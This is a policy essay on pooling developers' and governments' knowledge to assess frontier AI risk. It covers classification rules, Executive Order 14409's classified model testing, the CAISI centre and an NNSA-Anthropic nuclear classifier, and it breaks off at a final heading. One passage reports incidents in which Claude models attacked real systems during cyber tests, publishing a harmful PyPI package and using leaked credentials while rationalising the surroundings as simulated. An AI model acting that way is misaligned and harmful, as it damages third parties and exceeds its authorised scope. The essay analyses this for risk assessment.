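# Joint classified risk assessment of frontier AI: how developers and governments could pool what they know

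## What the developer knows and what the government knows

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models, and armed forces and intelligence agencies now use some of them under contract on classified networks. If a model fails there, the damage depends on how it fails and what people were relying on it for. The company's engineers know a lot about how it fails but usually very little about what people rely on it for, because the government keeps that secret.

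A joint risk assessment combines what the developer and the government each know. The developer knows the model's failure modes, the recurring ways in which it goes wrong, such as inventing facts or ignoring evidence. The government knows the operational consequence, which is what a given failure leads to in a particular mission.

American policy has mostly left developers' knowledge and the government's knowledge separate. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made an institute in the Commerce Department the companies' main contact for voluntary tests of new models, but the institute's responsibilities did not cover the government's own national security uses. Each agency considering such a use had to evaluate it itself. The memorandum also told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to account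 in their policies for "known AI failure modes" and for the difficulties of classification, which it listed as separate items. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that President Trump has since called for deeper partnerships between those agencies and AI companies. Executive Order 14409 added classified testing of some new models. *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models* (Edwards, 2026) presents the order as a measure for cybersecurity and secure deployment.

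### Levels, clearances and compartments

Presidents have set most of the rules on secrecy by executive order, though Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an authorised official may mark information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, including military plans, intelligence sources and methods, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that matter to national security.

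These rules cover only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. They ordinarily don't cover a company's notes on how it trained a commercial model, even if those notes would be valuable to a rival. The company protects them as trade secrets, and officials mostly see them by contract or by invitation.

A clearance is the government's approval for a person to receive classified information up to a stated level, but it does not entitle them to read everything at that level. According to the IT Law Wiki, a legal reference site, the three general conditions for access are that a person must show eligibility to the agency head, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know the information. Need-to-know depends on the person's task, so an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who maintains a model for an air force supply office is not entitled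 to see the navy's submarine patrol plans.

Compartments restrict access further. To protect a particular source, technique or project, an agency keeps a list of people it has "read in", and nobody else may see the material, whatever their clearance. Intelligence agencies call much of this material sensitive compartmented information. Special access programs protect information about some weapons and operations in the same way, and the government does not acknowledge that some of these programs exist.

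Nuclear secrets fall under their own law, the Atomic Energy Act. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in the 1946 act and redefined it in the 1954 act. Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials that go into them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it counts as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without an official having to decide so. The Department of Energy runs separate clearances for it, called Q and L, and a Top Secret clearance from another agency does not automatically give access to it.

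Suppose a company engineer who has spent a year studying how a model handles contradictory reports meets, in a secure room, the commander of a warning centre that uses the model. Even if both hold Top Secret clearances, the commander may not describe the centre's procedures until someone with authority over them decides that the engineer needs to know. If the procedures depend on an intercepted channel, the engineer must first be admitted to the compartment that covers it. The engineer has also signed a confidentiality agreement with the company and may need its lawyers' consent before discussing unreleased test results.

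Even if they get past these obstacles, the engineer cannot share the conversation with uncleared colleagues, who run the tests and could reproduce the fault. A summary would not help, because anyone who summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document. Under the 2009 order, officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification. For example, it may be public knowledge that a certain model tends to guess when its sources run out, and it may be no great secret that a certain centre relies on that model at night, but an adversary could combine the two facts to plan an attack.

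Under the rules, officials should, where practicable, write for the lowest classification possible and move the secret part into an addendum. This is one way to get a useful warning to a developer. It works best when someone already understands both the secret and the model well enough to know which part matters.

### The split of knowledge

A developer knows how it made its model, including what data it used, what behaviour training rewarded and what faults appeared along the way. It also has the test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a public summary of safety information for the company's November release, has chapters on data and training, the company's internal use of the models, biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, safeguards, and threat modelling, which means working out who might cause harm with a model and how. The developer can also replay a single failure,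 changing one detail of the setting to see whether it happens again. These tests help it learn which features of a situation trigger a fault, which may be the most valuable knowledge it has for a military user.

CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, has warned that private companies hold critical information about frontier capabilities and may resist disclosing it for competitive reasons. They may also hesitate to report harm for fear of damaging their reputations. CSET also found that government intelligence would help in assessing the risks of frontier models, but that some of it may be too sensitive to share because it could reveal sources or methods.

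The operator, meaning the military or intelligence unit that uses the model, knows things that laboratory tests cannot reveal. It knows whether a second analyst reviews the model's summaries or a lone duty officer acts on them. It may know that an adversary has been planting false reports in the channel the model reads. It also knows whether it can fall back on telephones and paper maps, how long the switch would take, and whether a mistake would waste a few hours or send aircraft to the wrong place.

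Fallback procedures deserve more attention than they usually get. A fact invented by the model may do no harm in a unit that checks every claim against a second source, but great harm in one that has cut its analysts because the model seemed reliable. A developer that examines only the model cannot know which kind of unit is using it.

Developers' and governments' knowledge overlaps somewhat, because government operators also see the model fail, sometimes in conditions that no company has thought to test. If a failure is classified, the people who could fix it may never learn of it.

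### Two failure modes from 2026

The first is guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. It then calculates a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model did not attempt. A model scores zero if it declines every question it can't answer correctly, however many it declines.

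The rate varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates in October 2026 of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That model ranked second on the firm's overall capability index, so general ability is not a reliable guide to this fault.

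The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one. An operator could easily misread a rate of 50% as meaning that half of all answers are wrong. The published scores imply that Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of the questions correctly and about 17% wrongly, and that Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly and about 5% wrongly. How often a model doesn't know the answer depends on what people ask it, and questions about a closed country's air defences are very different from questions in those six fields. The published scores don't show whether models guess more or less often on such questions, and a developer who is not allowed to see the questions cannot measure it.

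Assessments also go out of date quickly. The 59% figure for GPT-6 Astra's successor came 20 days after the 50% figure for Astra. When a contractor's employee produces something that may need classifying, the 2009 order gives the responsible agency 30 days just to decide whether to classify it.

The second failure mode is harder to quantify. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions in each case described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model on the open internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the online library that supplies code to most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into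 a security company's database.

Throughout, the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic at first largely accepted this, and in July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failure. It changed its view after researchers re-ran the model from chosen points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Fresh copies of the same model, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let the task continue, and that the model was reckless about harm.

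Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, failed differently. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The other model barely responded to evidence that its target was real. A commander would want to know which of the two models was in use on site.

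Anthropic's tests of these models before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack, and notes that the tests ran without the safeguards it ships with its products. Both points are fair for the general public but less reassuring for a military cyber unit, whose work may well consist of attacks and which may rehearse them on copies of real networks. The unit knows how closely its rehearsals resemble its operations, while Anthropic knows how its models behave when they cannot easily tell the difference.

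### Why exchanging averages fails

The developer and the government could keep their details secret by each sharing only an average. The developer would report how often the model fails, the government would report how much harm a failure does, and either could multiply the two to estimate the risk.

This gives the right answer only in a special case. Let P be the chance that the model fails in a given use and C the cost if it does. Write E for the average over all uses. Then the expected harm per use is

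E[PC] = E[P]E[C] + Cov(P,C)

The first term on the right is the product of the averages. The second, the covariance, measures whether P and C rise and fall together. The covariance is zero, and the shortcut works, if failures are as likely when the consequences are minor as when they are severe. If the model fails more often where the consequences are most severe, the covariance is positive and the shortcut gives too low a figure.

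An example with invented numbers shows how far off it can be. Suppose 99% of uses are routine and 1% are crises.

| Kind of use | Share of uses | Chance of failure | Cost of a failure | Contribution to expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.00099 |
| Crisis | 1% | 5% | 1,000 | 0.50000 |

The average chance of failure is 0.00149 and the average cost is 10.99, so their product is about 0.016 per use. The true figure, the sum of the last column, is about 0.50, or about 31 times as high. Both reports were accurate, but nearly all of the harm came from the covariance between the chance of failure and the cost, which neither side could calculate alone.

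The error is larger if the developer never tested anything like a crisis. It would then report the routine failure rate of 0.1%, and the product would be about 46 times too low.

A developer relying on the averages would also fix the wrong failures first. In the example, about two-thirds of all failures happen in routine use, so a developer counting failures would start there. Halving the routine failure rate would cut expected harm by roughly a tenth of 1%. A fallback procedure that reduced the harm of a crisis failure from 1,000 to 100 would cut expected harm by 90%, with no change to the model.

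There is a decent argument that the covariance is often positive in practice. Crises bring unusual inputs, deliberate deception and time pressure, all of which put a model in conditions its developer did not test. The Anthropic incidents arose in such an untested mixture of conditions. But people may check a model's work far more carefully when the stakes are high. If that checking let only one failure in 10,000 through in a crisis, the shortcut would overstate the harm in the example more than fivefold. Nobody can settle the sign of the covariance from general principles, and it may differ between two units using the same model.

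The developer and the government have to assess risk scenario by scenario. They need a shared list of scenarios, with the chance of failure in each and the harm a failure would cause. They should multiply the chance by the harm for each scenario, then add up the results. The developer estimates the chance of failure by testing the model under the conditions described, and the operator estimates the harm, allowing for any fallback.

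Not every engineer needs to see every war plan, because an operator could often describe the conditions that affect the model's behavior (conflicting reports, one tired reader, a rehearsal that looks like the real thing) without revealing the place or the target. This might be enough for known failure modes, but it is hard to list all the scenarios that matter. Anthropic did not think of the scenario that caught it out, and an official who has never studied how models fail would have little reason to suggest it. Finding the missing scenarios takes people who can question each other about both the model and the operation, and an institution could bring them together.

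### Four tests for an institution

An institution has to employ those people, give them security clearances and decide what happens to their findings. Four tests help to judge whether an institution can do this.

An assessment body is independent if it is free from control by the party it assesses and by its sponsor, the organisation that commissions or pays for the work. Its independence depends on who appoints and removes its members, who sets its budget and who decides its agenda. A body can be independent in only some of these respects. For example, members with secure terms may still be able to examine only the questions their sponsor gives them.

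A body is captured when its judgments come to serve the developer, agency or faction it should be judging. A charter can show a lack of independence, but capture can happen under excellent rules and is visible only in the body's conduct. If the only people who understand a model used to work for its developer and hope to return, they may favour the developer without being told to. Secrecy makes this harder to spot. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide errors or prevent embarrassment, but only people who already have authorised access can use its procedure for challenging a classification.

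Information access means what a body can see, and whether it sees it by right or by permission. A joint assessment needs the developer's test records, and perhaps the model itself, along with the government's incident reports and information about its missions. A host can withdraw permission when the findings become unwelcome. Access by right is more secure, though a body with a legal right to documents still needs to know which ones to ask for.

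A body's track record covers whether it found real faults, whether it was right, and whether anyone listened to it. Evidence about secret work tends to arrive late, through declassification, official inquiries or accidents, and a lack of known errors may only mean that nobody outside has been able to check. A body can also do well on some of these measures and badly on others. If its experts gave a correct warning and officials ignored it, the failure was in the arrangement around the experts rather than in their work.

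## Classified testing of new models under Executive Order 14409

The government can use its secret knowledge to test a company's model before release. President Trump set up such tests on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. He gave the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Participation is formally voluntary, but officials began holding models back before they had finished writing the rules, which they have kept secret.

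### The order step by step

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, gave three agencies 60 days to build the system: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

The agencies had to start with a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities", a fixed set of tests that gives each model a comparable score. They then had to choose a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Pentagon. "Such a determination" could refer to the choice of threshold or to the decision about a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards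 Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both.

Developers participate through a voluntary framework. A company can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. Partners such as operators of critical infrastructure are meant to use their early access to repair their own defences. The 30-day limit applies only to the period before the partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long they may have it before its public release.

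Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the agencies decide what is appropriate. No developer is entitled to learn its model's score or which tests produced it, and the order disclaims any right that a company could enforce in court. Only engineers with clearances and a need to know would see classified results.

The part of the order that sets up this system rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal forum, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one anyway. He would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and the order cites no such statute.

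The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear who has the resources and technical role to develop the benchmark.

### What the benchmark leaves out

A cyber benchmark measures how well a model can do things like find and exploit holes in software. This skill poses a serious risk, and officials worry about who might use it. The NSA is well placed to test for it because the agency knows a good deal about which systems are weak and how foreign states attack them. It can build that classified knowledge into a test without describing it to the developer.

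This risk is different from the one a commander takes by relying on a model. A cyber score does not show how often the model invents facts when its sources lack the answer, whether a second analyst would catch the error, how likely a failure is in a given mission, or how serious it would be.

The gap remains even when the mission is a cyber operation. The Claude models that broke into real companies during tests had plenty of skill, but one of them wrongly treated real systems as simulated. A capability benchmark would count the break-in as a success and might miss the misjudgement. The NSA may run tests like those Anthropic later used to find that fault, but the order does not require them.

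The order also draws on less of the developer's knowledge than it could. Companies provide access to the model but have no duty to hand over training records or the history of known faults. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Those questions would help, but nobody has to ask the military or intelligence unit that will use the model what would happen if it failed. Trump dealt with the agencies' own use of AI three days later in a separate memorandum, NSPM-11.

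Designation also applies to one model at a time. De Mooy (2026) objects in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that dangerous abilities increasingly come from systems of models that call on each other, share memory and use outside tools. Testers who examine a single model may miss what several can do together.

### The testing centre in the Commerce Department

Before the order, the government dealt with AI companies over testing mostly through a Commerce Department institute that the Biden administration had made their main contact. In 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it in that role, according to the centre's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which is the department's measurement laboratory. In the autumn of 2026 the administration, which now prefers the term "super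 intelligence", renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models for testing before release since 2024, under agreements with NIST. Many of the other leading companies joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The centre has carried out more than 40 evaluations. The Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's agreements did not require it to publish the results. It has published some findings, including work on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

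That stopped in June. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the centre to issue no more public reports on models within days of signing the order. Members of Congress from both parties objected. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), published by his office, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote about the reported halt to two White House officials, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In August the Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, why the findings on Chinese models had ceased.

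The halt is hardest to defend for the reports on Chinese models. Testing how a Chinese chatbot answers questions about Chinese politics can rely on public information, and publishing the results does not harm American companies. If officials had wanted only to protect secrets about cyberattacks, they could have kept publishing these reports.

### The shutdown of Anthropic's models

The administration did not use the order's process when it first restricted a new model. About a week after Trump signed the order, the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, called the ban "chaotic" and suggested it might preview how officials would regulate AI in practice.

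Accounts of the ban's scope differ. PYMNTS, a business news site, describes export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable that kept Anthropic from releasing its new product. The Congressional Research Service mentions one model that Anthropic had to suspend. De Mooy describes a 19-day shutdown of the company's frontier models. Customers who had built services on the models learned without warning that a government decision could cut off their access.

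Later in June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. According to De Mooy, the restriction lasted two weeks. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that approval had become an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He blamed a lack of preparation, saying nobody had hired the experts such work needs.

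Critics on the right and the left concluded that the order's promise of voluntary participation meant little. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress made the same charge in the title of *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. They have a point, because although the order compels nobody, the government can compel companies through export controls. A company deciding in July whether to volunteer a model had just seen the government use those controls on a competitor.

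This pressure probably helps the government obtain models, but it could easily make developers less frank. A company that tells the NSA about an alarming fault in an unfinished model may give officials a reason to block it. Nothing in the order protects developers that volunteer bad news, which a joint assessment depends on.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

In July the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft of the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies returned joint edits (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). The White House then announced that it had met the 1 August deadline. It would not tell reporters what the framework contained or when companies would start using it.

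The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". On 4 August White House staff went over the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies, researchers and allied governments would have to guess at its contents. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) noted that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. By September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right were asking the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI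 framework* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 1 September it sued two White House offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group wants models tested but sued because it objects to officials choosing which products companies may release, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

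The first batch of documents came quickly and ran to 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything. He learned little except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused the narrowed request on 30 October. The government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, but had to supply an index describing each one. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the index's contents.

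| Withheld records | Pages | Date (2026) | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

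The index is more informative than the blacked-out pages. Officials were approving partners by 25 June, five weeks before they finished the framework, and they sent 28 approval messages in 12 weeks. This shows that the process for deciding who gets a model was running. The index contains no test results, but Protect Democracy had not asked for any. It had asked for the legal authority behind the framework, and the only record the government offered on that point was the draft order from May.

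The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. The national security exemption covers properly classified information, and the government warned in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage". Either the government classified all or part of the framework after the official spoke, or the official was speaking imprecisely.

### The case for secrecy and speed

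There are reasonable grounds for keeping the tests themselves secret. A published benchmark would show foreign intelligence services which attacks the NSA fears most. Developers could also train their models to do well or badly on it, and the score would then mean little. De Mooy, a critic of the secrecy, accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle and that some technical detail should stay classified. The government also has an argument for withholding the partners' names. It told Protect Democracy that it had drawn them from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence.

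Congress can take years to pass a law, while a company may replace a model within weeks. The James Madison Institute wants companies to share with CAISI any model that has materially new abilities a few weeks before release, so that the government has time to spot threats and prepare a response. This would require no new law. The institute also warns that any regulatory choke point, however well designed, will in time become a tool of political power. That warning supports voluntary testing, but it is hard to read as a defence of what happened in June.

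The case for secrecy is weaker for the rules than for the tests. A developer could know what kinds of ability trigger a review, how long the review may last and who hears an appeal without learning any of the test questions. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls, under which the government for decades published simple thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. Officials could do the same here. The threshold would need frequent revision because models' abilities change faster than key lengths did, but that inconvenience does not justify hiding it.

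### Independence and capture

The testers are formally independent of the developers, who do not pay the NSA or appoint its director, but they have almost no independence from the government. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch a mistake such as a badly chosen threshold. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the standards. It concedes that this would take extra time and money, but considers the burden manageable.

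The NSA also has an interest of its own. In August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA breaks into foreign networks, and a very capable model could help it do so. That does not make its tests dishonest, but it gives the agency a reason to value a model for the same skill that it is supposed to treat as a danger.

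The Commerce Department's centre is unlikely to provide a second opinion, given its recent history. In April the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, and removed him after four days. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The Washington Post, as relayed by the trade publication MeriTalk, reported instead that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic.

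A director who recently worked for a company he will assess has an obvious conflict of interest, and the White House was entitled to worry about it. But most people who understand frontier models from the inside learned about them at a handful of firms, and a body that excludes them all loses much of the knowledge it needs. The usual remedy is to recuse such a person from decisions about the former employer. Removing a director within the week mainly shows the next one that the job is insecure.

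Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that the centre's next head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Since then the director of NIST has run the centre in addition to NIST. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

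A month later the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

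An informal reporting line makes it harder for Congress to hold anyone accountable than a formal one does. When the law or a charter puts a body under the White House, Congress knows whom to question about a suppressed report. If staff answer to the Commerce Department on paper but to the White House in practice, the department and the White House can each refer the question to the other.

Regulatory capture is harder to establish. Three of the companies with models in government testing edited the rules together, while smaller rivals and the public could not read them. Regulators routinely consult the firms they oversee, and these firms know things about testing that officials don't, but this case is suspicious because nobody else had a chance to object. The choice of partners raises a similar worry. If officials draw the list from the developers' customers, existing customers of the largest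 companies get the strongest models first. De Mooy puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 and finds no published criteria for approval.

There is also evidence that the administration has put pressure on the companies. Protect Democracy accuses it of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Burns's removal fits that pattern if the Post is right about the reason. This evidence shows that the people who run the tests depend on officials who have, or at least appear to have, favourites among the companies, but it does not show that anyone has changed a test result.

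### Information access and track record

Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major companies decline, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. The threat of export controls may make it hard for developers to refuse, but a reluctant company can still hand over its model and withhold its worst test results.

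Developers see only what the agencies choose to show them. If the NSA finds that a model can break into a type of system used at military bases, it can restrict the model without telling the company which ability prompted the restriction. The company's engineers then cannot look for the cause of that ability, and the next model may well have it too.

The public has very little evidence for judging the testing's track record. CAISI's earlier reports let outsiders check some of its work. Since June the visible results have been a 19-day shutdown, a two-week delay and 28 messages about who may have early access. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot judge whether Anthropic's models posed a danger that justified the ban, or whether anything about them had changed by the time it ended. In September Trump added a voluntary safety pact under which he asked the leading companies for "tremendous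 self-policing". By early November, according to ABC News, his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

De Mooy suggests that the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, and that it give prompt notice, with a reason, whenever it restricts a model. None of this would reveal what a test contained. Congress could then see whether reviews overran their 30 days and how often they led to restrictions. To learn whether the testers were right, Congress would need people with security clearances to read the assessments and compare them with what the models did after release.

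## Nuclear weapons experts testing Claude

In April 2024, two years before Executive Order 14409, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing in secret whether Anthropic's Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The NNSA is the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. It later told Anthropic's engineers what to look for.

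### Claude in a Top Secret cloud

A private company cannot assess alone whether Claude's answers would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because that requires knowing how the weapons work, and much of that knowledge is Restricted Data. An Anthropic engineer might not be able to tell whether an alarming answer was correct, and might miss the important sentence in an answer that looked harmless. NNSA's specialists could make these judgments, but they could discuss them only in a secure setting.

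Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use and put it in a Top Secret environment, where nuclear weapons experts could test it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that the company believed no frontier model had run in such an environment before. The experts red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. The public could already use both models, so the tests served to improve safeguards and could not delay a release.

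Anthropic did not disclose what the specialists found, because the subject was sensitive. It told Axios that it planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Outsiders still cannot tell whether Claude ever gave an expert cause for alarm. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke only of outputs that "could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks".

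CSET has cited the arrangement as a working partnership. It wants the Commerce Department's testing centre and the national laboratories to continue similar work on chemical and biological risks, using classified datasets.

### Turning secrets into a list

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list is controlled but not classified. Anthropic says NNSA wrote it that way so that the company's own team could work with it.

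Engineers without clearances then used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations with Claude as harmful or benign. Anthropic compares it to a spam filter.

The list could be given to uncleared colleagues without breaking the ban on passing them secrets, and other companies could use it too. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA.

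The translation also loses information, because a list of danger signs can itself give secrets away. A reader who finds an unexpected topic on it may infer that the topic matters to weapon design. NNSA therefore had good reason to leave out such topics or describe them vaguely, even though they may be the signs that best distinguish a serious bomb-maker from a curious student. Anthropic cannot tell how much NNSA left out without seeing the secrets. The public can check even less, because it sees neither the list nor the test questions.

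Anthropic, for its part, could not share its users' conversations with NNSA, and it describes bridging the gap between the two organisations as harder than the technical work. It instead used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of synthetic conversations, some harmful and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using NNSA's comments and repeated the cycle.

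### What 96% accuracy means

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had labelled 96.2% of the test prompts correctly, catching 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagging none of the benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* noted that the classifier had therefore passed 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

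The make-up of the test follows from these figures. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if h is the share of prompts that were harmful, then

0.052 × h = 0.038

and h is about 0.73. In a set of 300, roughly 220 prompts would have been harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier would have missed 11 or 12.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to estimate the false alarm rate with much confidence. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Even a 1% error rate matters a great deal when nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose that one in 10,000 is harmful. In a million conversations, such a classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

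The 94.8% detection rate also covers only the kinds of danger that NNSA was willing to describe. Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's list and the test from NNSA's examples, and the list and examples both had to be safe to share. If the agency withheld a danger sign from both, the classifier would not be built to detect it and the test would not reveal the omission. The agency could measure how well the classifier detects withheld dangers without revealing them, by running secret prompts through a copy of it in the Top Secret cloud and telling Anthropic only how many it missed. Anthropic's account of the project describes no such test.

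It is also unclear whether the final figures came from prompts that were not used to train the classifier. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test it. If the two sets overlapped or were very similar, the published accuracy is probably too high.

### The classifier in real use

Anthropic began running the classifier on a percentage of real conversations with Claude. Real users were more varied than the invented ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, provided the missing context and showed that these conversations were harmless. Anthropic reasonably concluded that the tools work better together.

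In the company's main example of a success, the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude and did not know about the classifier. This shows that it works on people who make no effort to avoid it. A spy or terrorist would presumably try to disguise the question, and neither this episode nor the published test figures show how well the classifier detects disguised questions.

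Anthropic also decided for itself which alarms were false. That takes no special knowledge when a user asks about a missile strike in the news, but it is harder when a technical conversation looks like a student's homework and only a weapons designer would recognise one question as unusual. NNSA has experts who could judge such a case, but they had agreed to work from synthetic conversations to keep users' real ones private.

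### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

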